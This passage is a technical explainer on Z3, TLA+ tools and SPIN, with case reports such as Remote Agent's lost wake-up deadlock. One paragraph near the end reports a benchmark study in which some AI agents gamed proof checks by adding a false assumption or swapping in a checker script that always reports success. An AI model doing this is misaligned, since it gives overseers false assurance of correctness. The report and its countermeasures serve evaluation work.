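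Z3 handles arrays mainly with one rule. After a program writes v at position j, reading position i returns v if i = j and the old content of position i otherwise. Z3 uses this rule to reduce arrays to uninterpreted functions, about which a solver may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. That assumption can be enough to show that constraints contradict each other. Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues give the example a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))) and a ≠ f(a). Applying f to both sides of the first constraint gives f(a) = f(f(f(a))). By the second constraint, the right-hand side equals a, so f(a) = a, which contradicts the third.

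The theory solvers often need each other's results. Suppose a heater program writes the temperature limit 80 at position j of a settings array, then reads position i and stores the result in r. Z3 must decide whether r can be above 85 if i ≤ j and j ≤ i. The arithmetic solver deduces that i = j and passes this equality to the array solver, which deduces that r = 80. The arithmetic solver then finds that this contradicts r > 85, and the Boolean solver receives a clause stating that i ≤ j, j ≤ i and r > 85 cannot all be true. Because other solvers depend on such equalities, Z3's arithmetic solver has a fast method for finding variables that must be equal.

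### Decidable theories and the answer "unknown"

A theory is decidable if some procedure always stops with the correct answer. For formulas without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), the position is as follows:

| Constraints | Example | Decidable? | Z3's main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, real numbers | x + ½y ≤ 3 | Yes | Simplex |
| Linear, integers | a + 3b ≤ 3 | Yes | Simplex, cuts and branching |
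| Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers | x + 1 = 0 in 8 bits | Yes | Translation into Boolean formulas |
| Arrays and uninterpreted functions | a = f(f(a)) | Yes | Reasoning about equalities |
| Polynomials, real numbers | x² + y² < 1 | Yes, at great cost | Several partial methods, then an algebraic procedure |
| Polynomials, integers | x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 | No | Partial methods |

Besides `sat` and `unsat`, Z3 can return `unknown`, which means it stopped without finding a solution or proving that none exists. This result is not evidence that a safety property holds or that it fails. Z3 may also run indefinitely, so engineers usually set a time limit.

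Z3's answer can change from one version to the next. Its *RELEASE NOTES* for version 5.0.0 list a fix that makes two parallel solvers return `unknown` where they used to run forever, and another that stops Z3 from giving up on problems it can solve. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library*, the listing of Z3's Python packages, shows six releases between 14 October and 11 November 2026, the latest being 5.4.1.0. A team that wants to repeat a proof later should record the version it used.

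Arithmetic becomes non-linear when a formula multiplies two variables, as in power = voltage × current. According to *Arithmetic*, a chapter of Microsoft's official Z3 guide, this takes a great deal of computation even over the real numbers, and Z3's procedure for it is incomplete. Z3 tries faster methods first. For example, if the voltage lies between 0 and 240 volts and the current between 0 and 12 amperes, multiplying the upper bounds shows that the power cannot exceed 2,880 watts. If the faster methods fail, Z3 uses a general procedure for polynomials, whose running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

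Which method succeeds can depend on small differences in how an engineer writes a formula. Bjørner and Nachmanson give the example x ≥ 2, y ≥ −1 and z ≥ 2. If the product is written as x(y + z), the bounds immediately show that it is at least 2, because y + z is at least 1. If it is written as xy + xz, bounding each term separately doesn't show this, because xy has no lower bound. Z3 tries to regroup such sums, but it cannot try every regrouping, so the run time is hard to predict.

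Quantifiers cause a different difficulty. To use a statement about all x, Z3 must choose particular values of x, and there may be infinitely many. It relies largely on patterns, which link a quantified statement to terms that already occur in the formula. Suppose an engineer states that the temperature rises by at most two degrees per second:

for all t: temp(t + 1) ≤ temp(t) + 2.

With the pattern temp(t), the term temp(0) triggers the statement for t = 0. This creates the term temp(1), which triggers the statement for t = 1, and so on without end. Microsoft calls this a matching loop and notes that Z3 uses many heuristics to break them. A narrower pattern creates fewer terms but may leave out the one the proof needs. No procedure can decide all formulas with quantifiers, but Z3 decides several restricted classes.

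### From one formula to a running controller

The interlock formula describes a single decision, whereas a controller makes one decision after another. To describe a controller over time, an engineer writes three formulas about its state s. I(s) means that s is a starting state, R(s, s′) that the controller can go from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) that s satisfies the safety property. Bounded model checking makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment and asks whether a run of at most k steps can violate P:

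I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett and Tinelli list this technique among the uses of SMT solvers in model checking. Apalache applies it to TLA+ specifications.

For the original heater with three modes, the formula is unsatisfiable with k = 1. With k = 2, it is satisfiable, and the solution is the two-step counterexample. After the repair, the formula is unsatisfiable for every k, but each query covers only the first k steps. If the heater takes one step per second, a query needs k = 86,400 to cover a day.

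Induction can cover all steps with two short queries. P is an invariant if both of these formulas are unsatisfiable:

- Base: I(s) ∧ ¬P(s)
- Step: P(s) ∧ R(s, s′) ∧ ¬P(s′)

The base query shows that every starting state satisfies P, and the step query shows that no step leads from a state that satisfies P to one that violates it.

The repaired heater fails the step query, even though its property is true. Let P be "in shutdown mode the element is off". The state "alarm, on" satisfies P, because P only restricts shutdown mode. If the next reading is critical, the controller moves to shutdown without changing the element, which gives "shutdown, on" and violates P. The heater can never be in "alarm, on", because it switches the element off when it enters alarm mode, but the step query doesn't check whether the starting state is reachable.

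The remedy is to prove a stronger property. Let Q be "the element is on only in normal mode". Q holds at the start, and each rule preserves it, because a step from normal to alarm or shutdown switches the element off and no step from those two modes switches it on. Both queries are therefore unsatisfiable for Q, so Q is an invariant, and P follows from it.

With k-induction, the engineer can sometimes avoid looking for a stronger property. The base query shows that the first k states of every run satisfy P, and the step query assumes P for k consecutive states instead of one:

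- Base: I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ₋₁))
- Step: P(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

For k = 1, this is ordinary induction. For the heater, increasing k alone does not help, because the unreachable state "alarm, on" can repeat for as long as the reading stays high. So for every k, the step query has a solution in which the heater stays in "alarm, on" and finally shuts down.

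The engineer can exclude this solution by requiring all the states in the step query to be different. The requirement is safe because a shortest run to a violation never visits the same state twice. With k = 2, the query can now be satisfied only if a different state leads to "alarm, on". None does, so the query is unsatisfiable and P is proved. In a finite system, this method succeeds for every true invariant once k is large enough, though that k may be impractically large. In a system with infinitely many states, it may never succeed.

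Z3 can also search for the stronger property itself. Its engine SPACER accepts formulas with an unknown condition Q and looks for a definition that makes them all true:

- I(s) implies Q(s).
- Q(s) and R(s, s′) together imply Q(s′).
- Q(s) implies P(s).

Any such Q proves that P is an invariant. The search may never end, because no procedure can find a suitable Q for every program with unbounded numbers.

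### Z3 behind program verifiers

A program verifier generates such formulas from a program and its contract. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the repaired interlock is:

```
method SetHeater(T: int, override: bool) returns (heater: bool)
    ensures heater ==> T < 100
{
    heater := T < 90 || (override && T < 100);
}
```

The `ensures` line is the contract, which the result must satisfy for all inputs. Dafny translates the method into Boogie, an intermediate language for verifiers. Boogie's verifier then combines the method's effect with the negated contract and passes the formula to Z3. If the method contained the original rule, Dafny would report that the contract might not hold.

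For a loop, the programmer must usually supply an invariant, and the verifier generates a base query and a step query for it. A true invariant may fail the step query, as the heater's property did, and the programmer must then strengthen it. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's contract instead of its code. This keeps the formulas small, but a contract that leaves out a necessary fact can make the proof fail.

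SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language for software that needs high assurance. Its verifier, GNATprove, checks contracts and run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. Division needs its own check because Z3 does not treat division by zero as an error and allows the result to be any value, as Microsoft explains in its guide. GNATprove can send each formula to several solvers, including Z3, cvc5 and Alt-Ergo. A proof from any of them is enough, so another solver may still prove a formula for which Z3 returns `unknown`.

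The needs of such verifiers have also influenced Z3. In *Internals of Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, Bjørner and Nachmanson (2025) name Dafny as the first user of one of Z3's methods for non-linear arithmetic.

When a verifier rejects a program, the program may be wrong, the contract or invariant may be too weak, or Z3 may have missed a proof that exists. Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller trace some false errors to patterns so narrow that Z3 never applies a quantified statement the proof needs, in *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (Extended Version)*. The developers of F\*, another language with a verifier based on Z3, switch off Z3's more elaborate techniques for handling quantifiers as "too unpredictable" and rely on patterns alone, according to F\*'s *Quantifiers and patterns*. Programmers then have to write good patterns themselves, which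 requires some knowledge of how Z3 searches.

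## How TLA+ describes and checks concurrent behaviour

To check a controller with Z3, an engineer writes one formula for its starting states and another for its permitted steps. TLA+ is a language for writing such formulas, along with a third kind that requires certain steps to happen eventually. Engineers can check the same specification with a separate tool, either TLC, Apalache or the TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS), and the runs covered by a positive result depend on the tool.

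TLA+ can express more than any of these tools can handle. It is based on ordinary set theory, so a specification can describe any number of controllers and a channel of unlimited length. Merz (2019) recalls in *Formal specification and verification* that Lamport was very sceptical at first when Yuan Yu proposed a model checker for TLA+, because no program can list all the behaviours that such formulas allow. Yu's checker, TLC, accepts only part of the language and checks one finite instance at a time.

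### Two controllers and a slow channel

Suppose a primary controller commands a valve while a backup stands by. The primary regularly sends a heartbeat, a message showing that it is still running. From time to time the backup checks whether a heartbeat has arrived since its last check, and takes command if none has. The channel can delay a heartbeat for any length of time. The two controllers must never command the valve at the same time.

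```
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES primary, backup, transit, heard
vars == <<primary, backup, transit, heard>>

Init == /\ primary = "command" /\ backup = "standby"
        /\ transit = 1 /\ heard = TRUE

Send    == /\ primary = "command"
           /\ transit' = transit + 1
           /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, backup, heard>>

Receive == /\ transit > 0
           /\ transit' = transit - 1
           /\ heard' = TRUE
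           /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, backup>>

Fail    == /\ primary = "command"
           /\ primary' = "off"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<backup, transit, heard>>

Check   == /\ backup = "standby"
           /\ backup' = IF heard THEN "standby" ELSE "command"
           /\ heard' = FALSE
           /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, transit>>

Next == Send \/ Receive \/ Fail \/ Check
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Check)

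AtMostOne == ~(primary = "command" /\ backup = "command")
```

The symbols `/\`, `\/` and `~` mean "and", "or" and "not". The variable `transit` counts the heartbeats in the channel, and `heard` records whether one has arrived since the last check. A primed variable, such as `transit'`, stands for the variable's value after the step. `Receive` is therefore a statement about two successive states, which TLA+ calls an action, rather than an instruction. It is true if the second state has one heartbeat fewer in the channel, `heard` is true in that state, and the other variables are the same. Without the `UNCHANGED` lines, a variable such as `backup` could take any value in the next state.

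### The standard form and stuttering

`Spec` has the usual form of a TLA+ specification. `Init` must be true in the first state. The symbol `[]` means "always", as in SPIN's formulas, and `[Next]_vars` means "`Next` is true of this step or no variable in `vars` changes". The last part, `WF_vars(Check)`, is a fairness condition.

The standard form always permits stuttering steps, which change none of the variables. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, explains why by comparing a run to the frames of a video. A faster camera records the same state in several frames, but it is filming the same system, so the longer video should satisfy the same specification. Lamport also gives the example of a clock that shows hours and minutes. If its specification required the minute display to change at every step, no clock anywhere could show seconds, because a second can pass while the minute display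 stays the same.

The grammar of TLA, the logic behind the language, enforces this. A temporal formula may contain an action only inside brackets that allow stuttering, and TLA has no "in the next state" operator for temporal formulas. SPIN's partial-order reduction needs a similar restriction.

Because TLA+ always allows stuttering, a system that stops forever satisfies both `Init` and `[][Next]_vars`. These formulas forbid wrong steps but do not require any step to happen.

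### The run with a late heartbeat

`AtMostOne` is false after only two steps:

| | Primary | Backup | Heartbeats in the channel | Heard since last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | command | standby | 1 | yes |
| After the first check | command | standby | 1 | no |
| After the second check | command | command | 1 | no |

The heartbeat that would have kept the backup in standby is still in the channel. It may arrive in the next step, but the backup has no rule for stepping down. Waiting for three or ten missed checks would not remove the error, because the channel can delay a heartbeat for any number of checks and the backup cannot tell a failed primary from a slow channel.

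One repair is a relay that lets the backup disconnect the primary from the valve. The backup opens the relay first and takes command only when a feedback contact confirms that the primary is off:

```
Check == /\ backup = "standby"
         /\ backup' = IF heard THEN "standby" ELSE "cutoff"
         /\ heard' = FALSE
         /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, transit>>

Cut   == /\ backup = "cutoff"
         /\ primary' = "off"
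         /\ UNCHANGED <<backup, transit, heard>>

Take  == /\ backup = "cutoff" /\ primary = "off"
         /\ backup' = "command"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<primary, transit, heard>>

Next == Send \/ Receive \/ Fail \/ Check \/ Cut \/ Take
```

Now the backup can take command only through `Take`, which requires the primary to be off, and no action turns the primary on again. With at most three heartbeats in the channel, the variables have 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 combinations of values. The system can reach 40 of them, and the other eight are the ones in which both controllers are in command.

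With the repair, however, a late heartbeat makes the backup disconnect a healthy primary. The result also depends on the relay and its feedback contact working as the model assumes.

### Making sure that someone takes command

A backup that never did anything would also satisfy `AtMostOne`. The designer therefore adds a liveness property:

`Live == (primary = "off") ~> (backup = "command")`

The arrow `~>` means "leads to", so `Live` requires that whenever the primary is off, the backup is in command then or later. Without fairness conditions, `Live` is false, because the primary can fail and the system can then stutter for ever.

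The condition `WF_vars(A)` requires an action A that remains possible to happen eventually, much as SPIN's weak fairness option does for tasks. In TLA+, this is

`[]([]ENABLED <<A>>_vars => <><<A>>_vars)`

where `<>` means "eventually" and `<<A>>_vars` is an A step that changes at least one variable. The repaired system needs weak fairness for `Check` and `Take`, so the last part of `Spec` becomes `WF_vars(Check) /\ WF_vars(Take)`.

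According to Merz, the usual way to prove such a property is to find a measure that decreases until the goal is reached. Here the measure can be 2 × `transit`, plus 1 if `heard` is true. Once the primary is off, it sends no more heartbeats. While the backup is in standby, each arrival then lowers the measure by 1 or 2, and each check that finds a heartbeat lowers it by 1. The measure cannot fall below zero, and fairness ensures that the checks continue, so some check must eventually find no heartbeat. The backup then enters `cutoff`, where `Take` remains possible until it happens.

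The channel needs no fairness condition, because a heartbeat that never arrives cannot delay the takeover. `Cut` needs none either, because if the backup never disconnects the primary, the primary stays in command until it fails.

Weak fairness would not be enough if the relay's feedback flickered, because `Take` would keep becoming possible but never stay possible. Strong fairness covers this case by requiring an action to happen if it is possible infinitely often. Every fairness condition is an assumption about the real system, here that the backup's computer keeps running its checks, and it sets no deadline for the takeover.

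### Refinement

In TLA, systems and properties are both formulas in the same notation. A detailed system therefore implements a simpler design if the system's formula implies the design's formula, as Lamport explains in *The Temporal Logic of Actions*. This relation is called refinement.

A simple design for the two controllers needs only one variable, the set of controllers in command. The set starts as {primary}, may become empty and may then become {backup}. A fairness condition prevents it from staying empty for ever. Here is how one run of the repaired system looks in this design:

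| Step of the repaired system | Controllers in command | Step of the simple design |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {primary} | Start |
| Check, heartbeat heard earlier | {primary} | Stuttering |
| Check, no heartbeat | {primary} | Stuttering |
| Cut | {} | Primary gives up command |
| Take | {backup} | Backup takes command |

The simple design has no heartbeats or checks, so without stuttering steps it would forbid this run, and no system with more detail could implement it.

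Merz gives three conditions for refinement. The starting states must correspond, every reachable step of the detailed system must be a permitted step or a stuttering step of the design, and the detailed system's fairness conditions must imply those of the design. The faulty controllers break the second condition when the set changes from {primary} to {primary, backup}. The repaired controllers meet all three, so every property of the design also holds for them.

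Konnov and colleagues use refinement to verify how a network of nodes detects that all work is finished. They first prove the required properties for a short specification of this task, then show that Safra's algorithm, which passes a token round a ring of nodes, refines that specification.

### What each checker's verdict covers

TLC starts with the states that satisfy `Init` and searches breadth-first, examining all states one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. When an invariant fails, the counterexample TLC reports is therefore as short as possible. For the faulty controllers, that counterexample is the run with two checks, whereas a depth-first search might first report a much longer one.

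The number of heartbeats in the channel has no limit, so the user must add a constraint such as `transit <= 3`. By default, TLC reports any state with no possible next step. The user has to switch this check off here, because the model ends when the backup is in command and the channel is empty.

If a complete search finds no error, the result holds for runs of every length, but only for the chosen instance and within the constraint. Konnov and colleagues introduced an error into Safra's algorithm that TLC finds with four or more nodes but that does not occur with three. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which an AI agent found that MongoDB's specification of database transactions let one transaction use two routers with different timestamps. Model checking had missed the error because its configuration contained only one router.

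Larger instances soon become impractical to check. For Safra's algorithm, TLC took 42 seconds to examine 1.3 million states with three nodes, and about 50 minutes to examine 219 million states with four. Konnov and colleagues considered six nodes hopeless. A constraint can also make TLC miss a liveness error if the violating run requires a variable to exceed its limit.

TLC can also follow randomly chosen runs. In a test with seven nodes, this exposed each of six errors deliberately added to Safra's algorithm in most attempts, which lasted two to three seconds. Kuppe (2023), in *TLA+*, reports an error in a Microsoft system that could give a group of servers more than one leader. Breadth-first search took two days on a powerful computer to find a 29-state run showing the error. A random search, adjusted to make failures rarer, found an 89-state run in about ten minutes. If a random search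 finds no error, that result covers only the runs it tried.

In its bounded mode, Apalache uses Z3 to check all runs of up to k steps, with data structures of limited size. It can work with unbounded integers, so the controllers need no limit on `transit`. A search with k = 2 finds the late heartbeat.

Apalache can also check an inductive invariant, using the base and step queries described for Z3. `AtMostOne` passes both queries for the repaired controllers when combined with a list of the values each variable may have. The result covers runs of every length and any number of heartbeats. Konnov and colleagues checked an inductive invariant of their short specification for 100 nodes in 20 seconds, although bounded checking had already slowed considerably with six nodes. According to Kuppe's 2023 account, Apalache did not support liveness checking, so `Live` would need another tool.

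With TLAPS, a person or program writes a proof and the tool checks it. For `AtMostOne`, the proof has the same two parts as the induction, followed by a step that draws the conclusion:

```
THEOREM Spec => []AtMostOne
<1>1. Init => AtMostOne
      BY DEF Init, AtMostOne
<1>2. AtMostOne /\ [Next]_vars => AtMostOne'
      BY DEF AtMostOne, Next, Send, Receive, Fail,
             Check, Cut, Take, vars
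<1>3. QED
      BY <1>1, <1>2, PTL DEF Spec
```

TLAPS turns each proof step into a formula and sends it to a suitable prover, often an SMT solver such as Z3. `BY DEF` lists the definitions a step needs, and `PTL` calls a prover for temporal logic. If the provers fail, the user must split the step into smaller ones.

The effort of writing a proof does not depend on the number of states, and a proof can cover any number of nodes. For Safra's algorithm, the proof of the main invariant took one person-day and was about 230 lines long. The liveness proof took slightly less time and was 245 lines long. In 2019 Merz still described TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, as limited to safety properties.

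| Check | What a positive verdict covers |
|---|---|
| TLC, complete search | Runs of every length in one finite instance, within any constraint |
| TLC, random search | Only the runs it tried |
| Apalache, bounded | All runs of up to k steps, with data structures of limited size |
| Apalache, inductive invariant | Runs of every length, with data structures of limited size |
| TLAPS | All runs of every instance that satisfies the stated assumptions |

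Each verdict also depends on the tool being correct, and researchers have found errors in both TLC and Apalache. A TLAPS proof similarly relies on the provers it uses. All these verdicts concern the specification, so engineers need other methods to check whether the code matches it, such as comparing recorded runs of the program with the specification.

Konnov and colleagues recommend starting with TLC on small instances, using Apalache for inductive invariants, and writing a proof only when model checking finds no more errors. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (Helwer, 2026) argues that automated proof may change the choice between model checking and proof. Engineers used to accept less certainty from model checking because proofs took far more work, but they can now pay for a decent chance of an automatically generated proof. Helwer expects people to keep using model checkers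 to test real programs, and sees the fact that they are easy to understand as a real but small advantage.

Cheng and colleagues measured how well AI agents write such proofs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties from 12 specifications. It proved all 15 safety and liveness properties of one protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, but no model proved the only refinement property in the test. In most failed attempts, the agent either did not find a strong enough invariant or did not connect its intermediate results to the final property.

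Some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, which makes any property provable, and another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers therefore protect the specification from changes and check each submitted proof in a fresh environment. An engineer who cannot follow a generated proof needs the same precautions, and still has to read the theorem and its assumptions.

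### What TLA+ cannot naturally express

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. In September 2026, Wayne, a TLA+ teacher, wrote *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) in response to claims that formal verification would solve the problems of software written by AI agents. Besides properties that nobody knows how to state as a formula, Wayne lists several that can be stated precisely but that TLA+ cannot express directly. Some of these have workarounds.

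An invariant describes one state and an action describes one step, so neither can directly express a property that spans several steps, such as "the backup responds within five checks". An auxiliary variable can help by recording part of the history without affecting the rest of the system. Here it could count the checks that the backup makes in standby after the primary goes off. With at most three heartbeats in the channel, the count never exceeds five: one check for an earlier heartbeat, three for those still to arrive, and one that finds nothing. "The count is at most five" is an ordinary invariant, although the counter adds states to the search.

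TLA+ orders events but does not measure the time between them. In *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, Lamport (2005) adds a variable `now` and an action `Tick` that advances it. Time limits are expressed with timers. For example, a heartbeat that must arrive within three seconds carries a timer that starts at three and counts down as `now` advances. If the timer reaches zero while the heartbeat is still in the channel, `Tick` cannot happen again until the heartbeat arrives.

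This makes it possible to repair the controllers without a relay. Suppose the primary sends a heartbeat at least every two seconds and each takes at most three seconds to arrive. If one heartbeat arrives immediately and the next, sent two seconds later, takes three seconds, they arrive five seconds apart. A backup that waits only four seconds can therefore take command while the primary is still running. Waiting more than five seconds prevents this. This version's safety depends on the three-second limit, which the relay version does not need.

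TLC can check such specifications if time advances in whole units, but larger time limits create more states. For one algorithm with six threads, raising the limit from 2 to 10 increased the number of states from 155,976 to more than 40 million. Uppaal, a checker designed for real time, was unaffected by this limit. But it ran out of memory on a leader election algorithm when message delays could exceed the interval between messages, while TLC completed those cases. A specification can also accidentally stop time by making `Tick` permanently impossible. Any claim about later moments is then trivially true, so Lamport provides a separate check that time can always continue.

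Wayne's list also includes properties of floating-point operations, and a clock or a history variable does not help with these. A designer can represent temperatures as whole numbers of tenths of a degree, but the proof then does not cover the real program's rounding errors.

A TLA+ property must hold for every run, so it cannot directly state that there is a run in which the backup takes command. Computer Things' *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023) describes a common trick, which is to have TLC check the claim that the backup never takes command. If it can, TLC's counterexample is a run in which it does. Two such claims need two separate searches, and the trick cannot show that a state is reachable from every starting state.

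**Comparisons between runs.** A designer may require that diagnostic messages never influence the valve. A counterexample consists of two runs with the same sensor readings but different diagnostic messages and valve commands. Requirements that compare runs in this way are called hyperproperties. In self-composition, the designer puts two copies of the system into one specification, so that each run of the combined system contains two runs of the original.

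Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* applies this method to two threads with the same race as the two valve tasks in the SPIN example. The property is that every run ends with the same count. TLC found a run of the combined system in which one copy ends with 1 and the other with 2. Lamport and Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (2021) extends the method to properties of the form "for all these runs, there is another run such that...", which include many security requirements. It uses stuttering steps to align runs that proceed at different speeds.

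A statistical claim such as "The backup takes command within five seconds in 95 percent of failures" concerns the proportion of runs, which two copies of the system cannot establish. Lamport and Schneider leave such properties aside because they require a probability for each set of runs. Wayne suggests other tools, such as the probabilistic model checker PRISM, whose language is more limited than TLA+ and has no tuples or strings. The designer can also export all the states that TLC finds and analyse them with separate software, but must still supply the probabilities.

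## Case reports from spacecraft, vehicles and industrial plant

The heater and the two valve controllers are small enough to follow on paper. Most evidence that SPIN, Z3 and TLA+ also help with real control software comes from case reports, in which engineers describe how they applied a tool to one system and what they found. One of the most informative concerns a spacecraft whose software contained the same kind of error in two parts of its code, only one of which researchers had checked with SPIN.

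### Remote Agent before its flight

Remote Agent was a program that could control a spacecraft without step-by-step instructions from Earth. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it in the 1990s and tried it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of activities, an executive carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults.

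*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they checked the core of the executive with SPIN in April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development. The executive's tasks could have conflicting requirements, such as one needing the camera on while another needed it off, so each task had to reserve the condition it needed in a lock table before bringing it about. A database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. If a reserved condition failed, a background task called the daemon was supposed to detect the mismatch between the table and the database and interrupt the tasks that depended on the condition. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

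The researchers translated this part of the program from Lisp to Promela by hand. About 3,000 lines of Lisp became 500 lines of Promela, with a limited number of tasks and conditions. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one more week. Each version of the model typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN took at most 20 seconds to check it, so almost all the time went into human work.

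They checked two properties:

- Every task releases all its locks before it ends. An assertion at the end of each task expressed this.
- Whenever a reserved condition fails, the tasks that depend on it eventually stop. In LTL, this was `[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)`.

The work revealed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency that ran some code twice. The error in releasing locks could occur only during a very short interval. The programmers had made sure an interrupted task would still release its locks, but had not protected the release itself from interruption. If the daemon interrupted a task just as it was about to release a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in the table.

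All five errors found in the model were also in the Lisp program. But the researchers had simplified the program informally, without proving that the simplification preserved every error, and they acknowledge that they may have left some out. Their work therefore found errors but did not prove that the executive was correct. Remote Agent's programmers said the work had located errors they would probably not have found otherwise and had identified a major design flaw.

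### The lost wake-up

One of the errors that violated the second property was in the daemon. The program kept a counter for each kind of event, such as a change to the database. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with the values it remembered. If they had increased, something had changed while it was working, and it repeated its check. SPIN found this run:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything consistent.
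2. It compares the counters, finds no new events and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a reserved condition fails. The counter increases and the program sends a wake-up signal, but no task is waiting for it yet.
4. The daemon goes to sleep without noticing the failure.

The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the wait into a critical section, which is a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

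Two years later, the same pattern stopped Remote Agent in flight. This time it involved two tasks of the executive that activated each other, each waiting for an event that the other one signalled. In simplified form, the first task ran this loop:

```
loop
    if my_count == event1.count      /* nothing new? */
        wait for event1
    my_count = event1.count
    signal event2
```

The deadlock arises if the second task signals at the wrong moment:

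| Step | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no new event 1 and decides to wait | Still working |
| 2 | Has not started to wait | Signals event 1, which wakes nobody |
| 3 | Starts to wait for event 1 | Still working |
| 4 | Waiting | Starts to wait for event 2 |

Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send.

### The flight and the weekend search

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that about 20 hours later it failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, stopped the experiment, and identified the missing critical section by late afternoon.

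The two tasks had gone through the same race thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Havelund and colleagues add that the deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The testing was careful, and Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and corrected over 800 errors in six months, although Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months. However, the most realistic test equipment was in great demand and ran no faster than the spacecraft, so the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one such system. Testers also could not control the order in which the tasks took their steps, and the deadlock depended on that order.

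The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives on Friday in a new six-hour experiment, with the error still in the code. Similar caution had already prevented corrections before the flight. As the flight approached, a board of senior project members had to approve every change, because even a small one could require extensive retesting. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Finding an error early, as SPIN did in 1997, therefore also means that programmers can still correct it.

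On the same Friday, the researchers at Ames began testing whether their methods could have found the error. They had the executive's source code and knew that the failure involved signals exchanged between the planner and executive processes, but they had no contact with the team that had already found the cause. One group read the code and selected about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday it gave these lines to a second group without revealing where it suspected the error. The second group wrote a small model in Java, which the Java PathFinder tool translated into Promela. On Sunday, SPIN reported a deadlock, which proved to be the one that had occurred in flight.

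Members of both groups recognised the pattern of this error from 1997, and Havelund and colleagues write that this greatly narrowed the search. Once they had focused on the right fragment, the abstraction took about two hours. They then used SPIN to confirm the suspected error in that fragment, rather than to search the whole program. The researchers also knew that there was an error to find, which an engineer checking a new program would not know.

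The event counters in the real program can grow without limit, but the researchers simplified the model by letting them run from 0 to 2 and then start again. This was risky because a counter returns to its old value after exactly three new events, so a task may fail to detect them. The researchers later used an abstraction tool to replace the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". The tool uses an automatic prover to work out how each program step affects these statements. Where the statements do not determine the result, the abstract program allows either value, which keeps the abstraction sound.

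The 1997 check could not have caught the flight error, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The researchers also wanted only to evaluate the technology and lacked the resources to verify the entire executive. The executive's developers had acknowledged the first error, but the same mistake appeared in new code.

### Why SPIN could model an AI system

Havelund and colleagues call the flight the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space. Remote Agent was symbolic AI, with rules, goals and constraints written by people. Researchers could read the Lisp code for every operation on the lock table and translate it into Promela. They could not have done this if a neural network had learned when to reserve or release a condition.

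Even with explicit rules, the SPIN model covered only part of the system. The planner had a different kind of problem: it worked correctly but sometimes did not find a plan within its time limit. One such case depended on how three durations compared: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next period for taking navigation images, and the time needed to turn towards the first asteroid. The team's tests covered every pair of parameter values but missed such problems. Promela is also poorly suited to finding them because it has no clock.

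However, SPIN can examine the rules that a planner receives. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues translate these rules into Promela, with one process for each activity. Their small example is a rover that can drill, send its results to a spacecraft and charge its battery. They have SPIN check the claim that no plan can achieve a given goal, so any counterexample is a plan that achieves it.

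The first plan SPIN found sent the results before the rover had drilled, because the rules did not require the data buffer to be full before sending. The researchers added this condition, and SPIN then found no plan. The battery started with 75 units and gained 25 from charging, but drilling used 70 and sending used 30. This left nothing, and the rules required at least 10. With a starting charge of 85 and a larger battery, SPIN found a suitable plan and confirmed that no plan could send results without drilling first.

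Engineers usually test such rules by generating about a hundred plans and inspecting them by hand, while SPIN can examine billions. For the planning model of a real satellite mission, the researchers claim to verify "with high probability" that no unsafe plans exist, which is weaker than a proof.

### A flight guidance system too large to search completely

The models of Remote Agent were small enough for SPIN to search completely. In *Flight Guidance System Validation using SPIN*, Naydich and Nowakowski (1998) tried SPIN on a much larger specification, which determines when an aircraft's guidance system switches between modes such as holding an altitude and following an approach signal. The specification had about 30 inputs, some with thousands of possible values, and about 60 internal variables.

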